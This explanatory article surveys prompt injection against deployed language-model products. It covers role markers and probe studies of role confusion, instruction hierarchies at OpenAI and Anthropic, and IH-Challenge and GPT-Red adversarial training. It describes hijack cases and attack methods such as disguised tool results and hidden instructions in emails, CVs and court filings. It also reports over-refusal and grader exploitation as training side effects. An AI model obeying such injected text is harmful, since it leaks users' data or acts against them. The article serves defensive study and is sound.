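# Prompt-injection and role-separation defences in deployed language model products

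## What is prompt injection, and why do models fall for it?

Prompt injection is an attack on products built around large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow an instruction the attacker had no authority to give. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted an example. Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a joke, and GPT-3 printed the joke. It did so again after Goodside added a warning about such tricks to the request.

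Little was at stake in 2022, because the user was usually the only other party to the conversation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says that a conversation may now include content from many sources, including the internet. Many products are also agents, in which the model uses tools to take actions such as browsing, sending email or running code.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages. In one of them, a stranger asks any AI assistant reading it to forward the user's home address, which appears in a delivery notice elsewhere in the inbox. If the assistant forwards the address instead of just mentioning the request in its summary, it has been hijacked. Attackers do write such emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed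 to manipulate both people and AI assistants. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's email.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The stranger's message is an indirect injection, meaning that a third party places the text in content the model reads, such as a web page, email, file or tool result. In a direct injection, the user types the text to override the system's or developer's instructions. A few days after Willison's post, for example, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to disclose its instructions. A direct injection usually harms the company that built the product, while an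 indirect one usually harms the user, who may never see the injected text.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get content that the model's developer trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a weapon. A user can attempt one in an empty chat where nobody else has given an instruction, so it need not involve a conflict of authority. Willison (2024) objected to people using "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. His test, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, is that there is no prompt injection unless an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Usage still varies. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI's own definition covers only injection by third parties, which leaves out direct injection.

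The distinction matters in practice. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who equate the two ignore prompt injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. A defence against one may also do nothing against the other. Forwarding an address is an ordinary task that an assistant should do when the user asks. The request to send the stranger the address is wrong only because it didn't come from the user, so a model that refused every request for dangerous content could still carry it out.

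### How a product assembles what the model reads

The model depends on labels to identify who made a request. The harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tool calls, labels every message with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A small program called the chat template then turns the messages into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes the special tokens that the template inserts to separate the messages.

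OpenAI documents the format in full for gpt-oss, its family of open models. One special token opens a message, the role follows it, another special token marks where the content starts, and a third closes the message. When the model calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output as a new message under the tool's name, and feeds the whole sequence back to the model. The documentation also ranks the roles from most to least trusted as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. When instructions conflict, those from the more trusted role prevail. This rule is called an instruction hierarchy, and developers train their models to follow it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that other model families write the same roles with quite different tokens.

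In the email example the sequence contains the following pieces.

| Text | Who wrote it | Role | Authority of any instruction in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the assistant, and a list of its tools (read mail, send mail) | The product's developer | Developer | Binding, unless the system message conflicts |
| The request to summarise today's email | The user | User | Binding, unless a higher role conflicts |
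| The call to the mail-reading tool | The model | Assistant | None over the user or developer |
| The day's messages, including the stranger's request for the address | Various senders | Tool | None: this is material for the summary |

The role in the last row records the channel through which the text arrived and gives little information about its author. A note from the user's employer and the stranger's request appear in the same tool message, under the same label. The harness cannot leave out the stranger's email, because the user asked for a summary of everything. The model has to read the request closely enough to report it without acting on it.

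### Why the markers do not bind the model

The markers are hard to forge. If someone types the characters of a special token into an email, the harness converts them into ordinary text tokens, so the genuine token never appears inside a message. A model can therefore determine the role of any text exactly by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) could do this with only two layers.

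Nothing forces a trained model to use that rule, however. A conventional operating system runs a permission check before an action and can block it, but a language model has no such step. The role marker is another token in the input, and it affects the prediction only as far as the model has learned to rely on it. The model can also learn to rely on other cues, such as style. In training data, short requests nearly always come from users and blocks of structured data nearly always come from tools, so a model that guesses the speaker from the style of the text will score about as well in training as one that reads the marker. The two methods give different answers only when someone writes a tool result that sounds like a user.

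Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent text placed under the wrong role marker. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. They then put the users' text from 200 real conversations under tool markers. In four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave that text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's, and at most a 20 per cent probability of being tool output. The probe readings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, all using the same command with different framing, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the command registered least as user text to 70 per cent where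 it registered most.

Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed commercial models, so Edelman and colleagues tested them by their answers and actions. When asked whether a snippet came from a tool, Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong if only the content was misleading, but it failed if the text imitated message formatting. GPT-5.4 tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers then combined misleading content with imitated formatting in AgentDojo, a standard test environment for injection. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it and when the request came in a tool result disguised as a user message. Across six models, the second rate was between 63 and 104 per cent of the first. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 per cent of the tasks when the user asked and 29.7 per cent when the request came in a disguised tool result. The similar rates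 suggest that it declined the rest because of what the tasks were, not because of who seemed to be asking.

A second test supports this. When the researchers drew the attacker's tasks from the same set of everyday chores as the user's, the attack succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which it succeeded in 72.5 per cent. The test was demanding because the attacker could insert any text into the tool result, whereas some products' tools would strip or alter parts of it. The figures measure impersonation of the user, so they do not estimate how often shipped products fail.

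Retraining can replace one weakness with another. The same researchers trained a small network on artificial conversations and then on examples with misleading content. The network stopped falling for the content but began to trust imitation formatting, which it had resisted before. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) suggests that more conspicuous, specially designed separators might still be too weak a signal. It instead changes the position numbers that the model receives, to leave a gap between system and user text.

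Models do not fall for every injection. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from an assistant by emailing it. None succeeded in 6,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. He credits the AI labs' training with making attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

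### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can enter SQL instead of a name and have the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query with a placeholder and passing the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets that input as an instruction.

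In 2022, Willison hoped that language models could take the instruction in one parameter and the data in another, as parameterised SQL queries do. A version of GPT-3 already had separate instruction and input fields, but attacks in the input field still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought a parameterised prompt would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architecture then in use.

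In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine already handles instructions and data differently, so the remedy only has to enforce that separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because its only operation is to predict the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking data as data and scanning for attacks all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

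David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but with a language model they should assume that some risk remains, limit what a misled model can do, and choose another technology if they cannot tolerate that risk.

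The argument's conclusion seems right, but one step needs qualifying because the special tokens do reliably record each message's channel in the input. A model could in principle learn to read that record without error, but this would still fall short of a parameterised query. A database's guarantee comes from the engine's code, which engineers can inspect, whereas they can only test a model's learned tendency to rely on its markers. OpenAI has reached a similar view, stating that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

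### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

If some injections will succeed, the harm depends on what they can reach. OpenAI analyses this in terms of sources, which are ways for an attacker to influence the model, and sinks, which are actions that do harm if the attacker controls them. In the email example, the source is the inbox, which anybody with the user's email address can write to, and the sink is the tool that sends mail. The assistant needs both to be useful, and neither is dangerous alone. A stranger's email cannot cause a leak if the assistant only displays summaries and has no other way to send data out, and a sending tool does no harm if only the user directs it.

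Willison gives a more specific test for exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. An agent is vulnerable when it has what he calls the lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant meets all three conditions, because its inbox contains both private data and untrusted messages, and its tool can send email. Data can also leave through a request for a web address or an image. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed, let an attacker extract sensitive data in this way with a single email.

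Removing any one part of the trifecta prevents the leak, but other harms don't require all three parts. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing a screening system to approve it. Nothing leaves the company, and the sink is the model's verdict. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes two similar court cases. Lawyers in Brazil added a line to a petition instructing the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, and the system flagged and blocked the line. A claimant in Connecticut hid white text in his filings instructing any AI reader to agree with him. He lost his electronic filing privileges, although the court did not use AI to review filings.

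### Where a product can intervene

A product can intervene at four points between the stranger's email and the loss of the address. One is the model's training, which can make the model less likely to act on the request. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail at this point. Another is the text the model reads. The harness can scan the inbox for suspected injections, or mark the messages as data before the model sees them. OpenAI cautions that scanning usually misses well-developed attacks, because recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

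A product can also restrict the actions the model may take. For instance, ordinary software could block mail to anyone outside the user's contacts. This control is deterministic, so it would hold even if the stranger's message had misled the model completely. Finally, the product can show the user the outgoing message and its recipient, and send it only if the user approves. The user could then see that the message would give their home address to a stranger, and stop it, provided they read it before clicking.

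## How are models trained to rank system, user and tool messages?

Before a developer can train a model to disregard the stranger's email, it has to decide whose instructions count. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document setting out their decisions. These documents describe intended behaviour, which training only partly achieves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it.

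### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The top level, root, consists of fixed rules in the Model Spec that nothing in a conversation can override, such as the rule against giving detailed steps for making a weapon. System-level rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers, the companies that build on OpenAI's models, rank next, followed by users. Guidelines rank below users and are defaults that context can override, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the default against swearing.

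Everything else has no authority by default. This includes tool results, the model's own earlier messages, file attachments, images and quoted text in any message. The model should treat an instruction in this material as information about the material rather than follow it.

The model should first gather every instruction in OpenAI's Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. In one example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may only give hints, so the model should keep to hints even when a student demands the full solution. The model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, so the assistant in a recipe app should decline to report the sports news even though the developer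 never mentioned sport. Lower-level text, including orders, moral appeals and arguments about interpretation, should not affect how the model reads higher-level rules.

The current order dates from September 2025. Until then, OpenAI's fixed rules had the same authority as system messages. *Model Release Notes* records that the company moved them up a level to make clear which rules no conversation could override. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 editions mention no change to the order.

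### Lowest rank or no rank?

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses a shorter order, much like the one in the gpt-oss documentation: system, developer, user, tool. This resembles the Model Spec's policy, but it gives tool results the lowest rank, whereas the Model Spec gives them no authority.

The difference is easiest to see in the formal version of the rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go through the roles from most to least trusted. Each role's instructions permit some set of responses, Cᵢ. The rule is then:

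Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Each role may narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow, and the model ignores a role's instructions if they would rule out every remaining response.

In the email assistant example, the user's request permits any response that contains a summary of the day's messages, and the stranger's request permits any response that sends the stranger the user's address. Some responses do both, so the sets overlap, and a model that follows the rule literally will write the summary and send the address. The rule blocks the leak only if the user's request also excludes actions that the user didn't ask for. A person would read the request that way without thinking about it, but that reading is not part of the ranking.

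The Model Spec avoids the problem by giving tool results no authority. In one of its examples, a web page contains an instruction for language models to add a link to their answers. The model should leave the link out even if adding it wouldn't contradict anything the user said. This is the safer policy for indirect injection, and calling tool messages a fourth rank is best taken as shorthand for it.

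### Anthropic's operators and users

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic names three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic itself, operators and users. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude, and they correspond to what OpenAI calls developers. Operators usually write Claude's system prompt, whereas OpenAI reserves system messages for itself.

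Anthropic uses analogies to explain how Claude should treat the two lower-ranked parties, operators and users. Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow instructions that have a plausible business reason even if the operator doesn't state it. By default, it should treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public who is using the operator's product. Documents, search results and tool results don't count as parties. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note that it contains them and then act on what the operator and the user want.

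The two companies therefore agree that text arriving through a tool has no authority of its own, which is the most important point for indirect injection. Both also rank the model's maker above the business customer and, in most matters, the business customer above the user. They differ in how they settle conflicts. OpenAI assigns each instruction a level and gives a procedure for comparing levels. Anthropic says its order is not a strict hierarchy. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of the trust it started with. OpenAI gets similar results by placing its protections for users at a level developers cannot override. OpenAI's approach should make the outcome of a direct injection easier to predict, while Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement.

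### How OpenAI first trained the hierarchy

The method goes back to Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that prompt injections, jailbreaks and attempts to extract a product's hidden instructions all work because models give text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. At that time the application's developer wrote the system message, so their ranking had no separate developer level.

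A model that never obeyed lower-priority messages would be immune to injection but nearly useless, because the user's requests are lower-priority messages too. Wallace and colleagues therefore divided lower-level instructions into aligned ones, which fit the higher-level instructions, and misaligned ones, which conflict with them or are unrelated to them. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, while a request to become a gardening helper is misaligned.

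The researchers produced the two kinds of training examples in opposite ways. For aligned instructions, they had a language model write compound requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split each one into parts, such as "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, then trained the model to respond as it would if the whole request were in the system message. They called this method context synthesis.

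For misaligned instructions, the researchers used a method they called context ignorance, training the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. Where no sensible answer was possible, they trained it to refuse. Narrow tasks such as translation or summary needed a further step, because the text being processed should never change the task. The researchers had a model generate injections, and collected good answers by temporarily adding a system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard the cases in which the injection worked anyway. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the temporary message, so that it would behave as if the message were always there.

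Wallace and colleagues handled indirect injection most simply, by assuming that every instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned. They trained a second model to insert instructions into the search results of ordinary web-browsing examples, rewarding it for confusing the model they wanted to protect. They trained the protected model to give the original answer despite the inserted instructions.

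The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had the same training without the hierarchy examples. The hierarchy training increased resistance to attack on every main test, by as much as 63 per cent for extraction of the system message. It also increased resistance by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training on it.

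The training also caused some over-refusal. The trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as often as the baseline on most tests, but it did worse on two deliberately difficult sets, one of innocent questions about the system message and one of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this. They also thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and they listed the blanket rule against following instructions in web pages as something to refine.

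### IH-Challenge

OpenAI published a successor in March 2026, a set of training tasks called IH-Challenge. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An obvious way to apply this is to generate conversations with conflicting instructions and reward the model for obeying the right one. OpenAI identified three pitfalls in doing so:

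- A model may fail a test of the hierarchy because the instructions were too complicated to carry out, in which case the score says little about how it ranks roles.
- Conflicts can be subtle, so developers often have another language model judge the responses, and that judge makes mistakes which the model in training can learn to exploit.
- A model can earn high scores through a shortcut, most often by refusing anything that resembles an attack.

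The task design addresses each of these. A task starts with a simple instruction from a more trusted role, for example to answer only yes or no, to include the word "kiwi", or never to reveal a certain PIN. The model then receives a message from a less trusted role that is meant to make it break the instruction. Any competent model can answer yes or no, so a failure probably means that the model followed the less trusted message.

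A short Python script grades each response by checking, for example, whether it contains the PIN or is more than one word long. Guo and colleagues confined the adversarial text to the less trusted role, so the more trusted instruction alone determined what counted as success. They could therefore write and test each script in advance, and it would stay valid whatever the attacker wrote later. A language model drafted the tasks and scripts, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only the scripts that sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand.

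The tasks were varied to keep the model from relying on shortcuts. Some impose a single constraint, and others combine two to six. Others ask the model to find a piece of information in a message and report it in a strict format. A final group penalises refusal. In one of these tasks, the model receives a password and a statement that it isn't confidential, and fails if it declines to share the password.

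The hostile messages come from a second language model without safety training. For each task, this attacker proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the script passed the response, and revises. When it stops or runs out of attempts, its final message goes into the task. The model in training then answers several times, the script scores the answers, and the researchers update the model. The researchers never update the attacker, but its attacks get harder because it tests them against a model that is improving. Guo and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to keep the model from losing other skills.

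### What the training gained and cost

The researchers applied this to GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the new model followed the more trusted instruction in 94.1 per cent of cases, up from 84.1 per cent. Some of those benchmarks resemble the training tasks, so the average slightly overstates the method's benefit, and the scores on separate tests are more informative.

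| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injection | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Answering harmless requests, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
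| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first two rows come from multi-turn conversations in which people had attacked earlier OpenAI models. These tasks are unlike those in training, and no script could grade them, so the gains suggest that the model learned something more general than how to protect PINs. The training made the model better at resisting users, but the third row shows no measurable improvement in putting OpenAI's messages above those of developers, its business customers. When the two conflicted, the retrained model followed the developer in 14 per cent of cases, the same rate as before.

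The injection score rose from 0.44 to 1.00, but that test is a fixed collection of attacks. A perfect score means that the model resists those attacks and that the test can no longer detect improvement. For a harder test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and let them revise their attempts. Those who broke a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually 510 dollars. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7 per cent against GPT-5-Mini-R, the retrained model, even though they made more attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R, about 52 compared with 33. The researchers also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of GPT-5-Mini-R, and the attacker's success rate started low but rose during training.

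The last two rows of the table show that the training also lowered two chat scores. The win rate, which comes from a private set of questions meant to represent valuable ChatGPT conversations, fell by about 7 per cent of its starting value. The preference score, which measures whether users would like the style of the answers, fell by about 13 per cent. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, while OpenAI's announcement lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions". That heading is fair for science and mathematics but harder to defend for the chat scores, which are closest to what a customer notices.

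Another experiment shows that the training trades protection against usefulness, so a developer cannot identify the better model from robustness alone. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise refusal, average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for complying with harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and helpfulness on sensitive topics from 0.773 to 0.613.

OpenAI describes GPT-5-Mini-R as an internal model, so its scores show what this kind of training can do but shouldn't be read as a product's scores. OpenAI has released the tasks for other developers to use.

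### Does the training teach roles or surface cues?

Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injection in two ways. It can reject the text because it came from a tool and so has no authority, or because it resembles attacks from training. Both methods work on familiar attacks, but only the first can be expected to work on attacks that look new.

Their probes of a model's internal activations can distinguish the two. In a closer study, they measured how strongly each part of a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b registered as the model's own reasoning. The reasoning passages scored 85 per cent with the correct markers and 83 per cent with every marker removed. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, so that all of it formally belonged to the user, the same passages again scored 85 per cent, with only a 2 per cent probability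 of being user text. In this case, the markers made almost no difference, and the style of a passage determined how the model registered it.

Style also affects what models do. Ye and colleagues took attacks that imitated the style of a trusted role and had another model paraphrase the injected text to remove that style but keep the argument. The attacks' success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Both versions arrived under the same role marker, so the paraphrase should have made little difference if the models had been relying on the markers.

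Position in the conversation can also act as a cue. The probes identified text less strongly as a system message the further it was from the start, and inserting genuine system markers later on had no effect. Ye and colleagues suggest this explains why long system prompts lose influence over a model, since the later parts no longer register as system text.

Training on roles can itself create this habit. Ye and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Role Separation* for the finding that fine-tuning a model to separate roles can teach it positional shortcuts. As with style, training rewards any cue that fits the examples, so if the trusted instruction always comes first, the model can learn to obey whatever text is near the start.

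IH-Challenge may have the same problem. Its tasks vary a good deal, but the hostile text is always in the less trusted role, and the more trusted instruction comes first in OpenAI's published examples. A model could succeed on tasks of that form by following the first instruction. However, GPT-5-Mini-R also improved on held-out attacks in which a user's message contained a fake system message, so it had learned more than a list of suspicious phrases, though this doesn't establish that it relies on the role markers.

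Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection by memorising attacks. This seems too strong as a general conclusion, because they probed only open models and did not probe GPT-5-Mini-R. But Edelman and colleagues found similar evidence in commercial models, where a disguised tool result worked about as well as the user's own request. Most plausibly, hierarchy training makes models considerably harder to attack, partly by teaching them what attacks look like, but has not yet taught them to identify reliably who is speaking.

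A model that resists data theft by treating uploads in general as suspicious is less useful, because it will also treat uploads its user wants as suspicious. Ye and colleagues argue that such a defence moves control from the person in charge to the model's judgement of what is acceptable.

### When the user hands authority to a document

Even a model that read every marker perfectly would face requests that the hierarchy cannot resolve, because users often want a model to act on instructions that somebody else wrote. A user may ask an assistant to follow the steps in a manual, or to do whatever a letting agent asks in an email. The manual and the email arrive as tool results, which have no authority of their own, but the user's request gives them some.

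OpenAI lets developers and users delegate authority to a document through an instruction in their own text, and the delegation can be partial. In one example, a developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to follow them only on style. The preferences include a closing phrase and a demand for shipping discounts. The model should use the phrase but refuse free shipping.

Delegation can also be implicit. When a programmer asks a coding agent to add a feature, the agent should normally follow the project's README file and its AGENTS file, which is written to instruct such agents. OpenAI added this point to the Model Spec in October 2025. Under the blanket rule that Wallace and colleagues used in training, a model would ignore both files, making it safer but poor at programming.

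The Model Spec replaces the blanket rule with a judgement about each instruction. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user might have intended an instruction but following it could do serious harm, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state its assumption. It should also consider where the text came from. It should trust an AGENTS file in the project's folder more than a stray text file in the user's downloads, and it should not trust a random web page at all.

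Even when a user explicitly tells a model to follow a document, the model still has to judge whether the document's instructions are plausible. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security updates on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has added directions to the page to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. Because the user told the model to follow the page, these directions don't conflict with the user's request, and comparing ranks doesn't reveal the problem. The model should stop because it recognises that no IT department would write them. OpenAI wants it to describe the suspicious steps and ask before taking any of them.

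The role can also be misleading when a user message contains text the user did not write. A user who pastes an article into a message may include an unread line at the end that asks for a search of their email. Under the Model Spec, the model should work out where the pasted text begins and ends and treat it as a quotation. The model has to infer authorship from content and style, which an attacker can imitate, but it has no better evidence in this case.

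Training for such cases is harder than training for plain conflicts, because a script that can check whether a response reveals a PIN cannot check whether a user would have wanted the third step in a manual carried out. That takes a human or model judge, which brings back the fallible grading that IH-Challenge was built to avoid. Attackers also have an incentive to write instructions that fit the job the user has delegated. If the user has asked the assistant to do what the letting agent's email requires, and the email asks for a copy of the user's passport, the request may be genuine or may come from someone posing as the agent, and the role marker is the same either way.

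## How do developers use automated attacks to harden their models?

An attacker can reword an injection until it fits the task the user delegated, so a model trained only on a fixed collection of attacks soon becomes vulnerable to new ones. Developers therefore use a second language model to invent new attacks, and run the two models against each other in a loop.

For the email assistant, the developer would start by giving an attacking model a goal, such as getting the user's home address sent to a stranger, and one place to write, such as the body of a single message. The attacking model drafts an injection. A copy of the assistant then summarises the inbox in a simulation that delivers no real mail, and a grader checks whether it tried to send the address. The attacking model revises the message based on what the assistant did and tries again. The developer can train the assistant on the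 attacks that work, rewarding it for finishing the summary and ignoring the injection. The developer can also patch the software around the model, for instance by improving a monitor. The attacking model then starts again on the hardened assistant.

Grading attacks was an early obstacle because an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that no single grader covers such a range of goals. Automated attackers also often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. The company proposed using more capable models to think up the attacker's goals and to judge whether an attack had met them.

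### The attacker built for ChatGPT Atlas

By December 2025 OpenAI was running a loop of automated attack and hardening on a shipped product, its web browser ChatGPT Atlas. In the browser's agent mode, a model views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to hijack this agent.

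While reasoning about an attack, the attacking model could send a draft to a simulator. The simulator ran the browser agent against the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model could revise and rerun the draft several times before submitting a final version. It learned more from these records than it would have from a pass-or-fail result. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so the attacking model had information that outside attackers lack.

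OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because harmful tasks such as making a bank transfer take many steps, and the attacker gets feedback on whether it has succeeded only late in the process. Most earlier automated attackers had found simple failures, such as getting an agent to output a particular phrase or make one unintended tool call. The Atlas attacker could lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In the published demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

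In response to these discoveries, OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent, giving priority to attacks that current agents still failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users in a security update. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, because the record of a successful attack can reveal a gap in monitoring or in the safety instructions that the harness adds to the input. When OpenAI sees real attackers using a technique, it can put that technique through the same loop. The company published no failure rates from before and after the update, so its account doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

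### Self-play in GPT-Red

OpenAI described a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that the usual collections of attacks are too small. These collections come from human red-teamers, prompted language models or real incidents, and a model can learn their patterns and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

OpenAI's GPT-Red paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the usual kind of training. It places Google DeepMind's 2025 study of Gemini among earlier projects that either prompted an existing model to attack or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. Christopher Choquette-Choo, a lead author on GPT-Red, also worked on the Gemini study, but the comparison is still OpenAI's description of its competitors' methods. It doesn't show whose products resist injection better.

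GPT-Red learns by self-play, which means that the attacker and the models defending against it train at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, a defending model, a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the scenario, and GPT-Red scores zero for them.
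4. The system inserts a valid attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from that point.
5. Graders check whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished its task, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

For indirect injection, GPT-Red, the attacker, earns a reward only if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the injection and completing the user's task. If an email assistant ignores an injected request but never writes the summary the user asked for, neither side earns a reward. This discourages the defender from avoiding attacks by refusing to do the task. The direct injection tasks extend IH-Challenge and often reward the two sides symmetrically.

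Each scenario has a threat model, which defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a small set of unimportant files. Depending on the scenario, this could be the body of an email, a calendar entry, the text of one web page, a banner advertisement or a downloaded report. It is not allowed to change trusted files such as the user's AGENTS file, so this training does not cover attacks through those files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content that it will replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also receives the full record of the defender's run and the probability the defender gave to each token. A real attacker would seldom know that much but might control more than one page or message.

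Wallace and colleagues built most of these scenarios by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary skills, so the developers can add attacks to a new kind of work as they teach a model to do it. The attacker's goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

### What self-play adds

Wallace and colleagues tested self-play in a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge tasks. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test draft attacks on the defender, and a self-play model that trained alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests kept out of training. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions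 of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept its old skills as it adapted to newer defenders.

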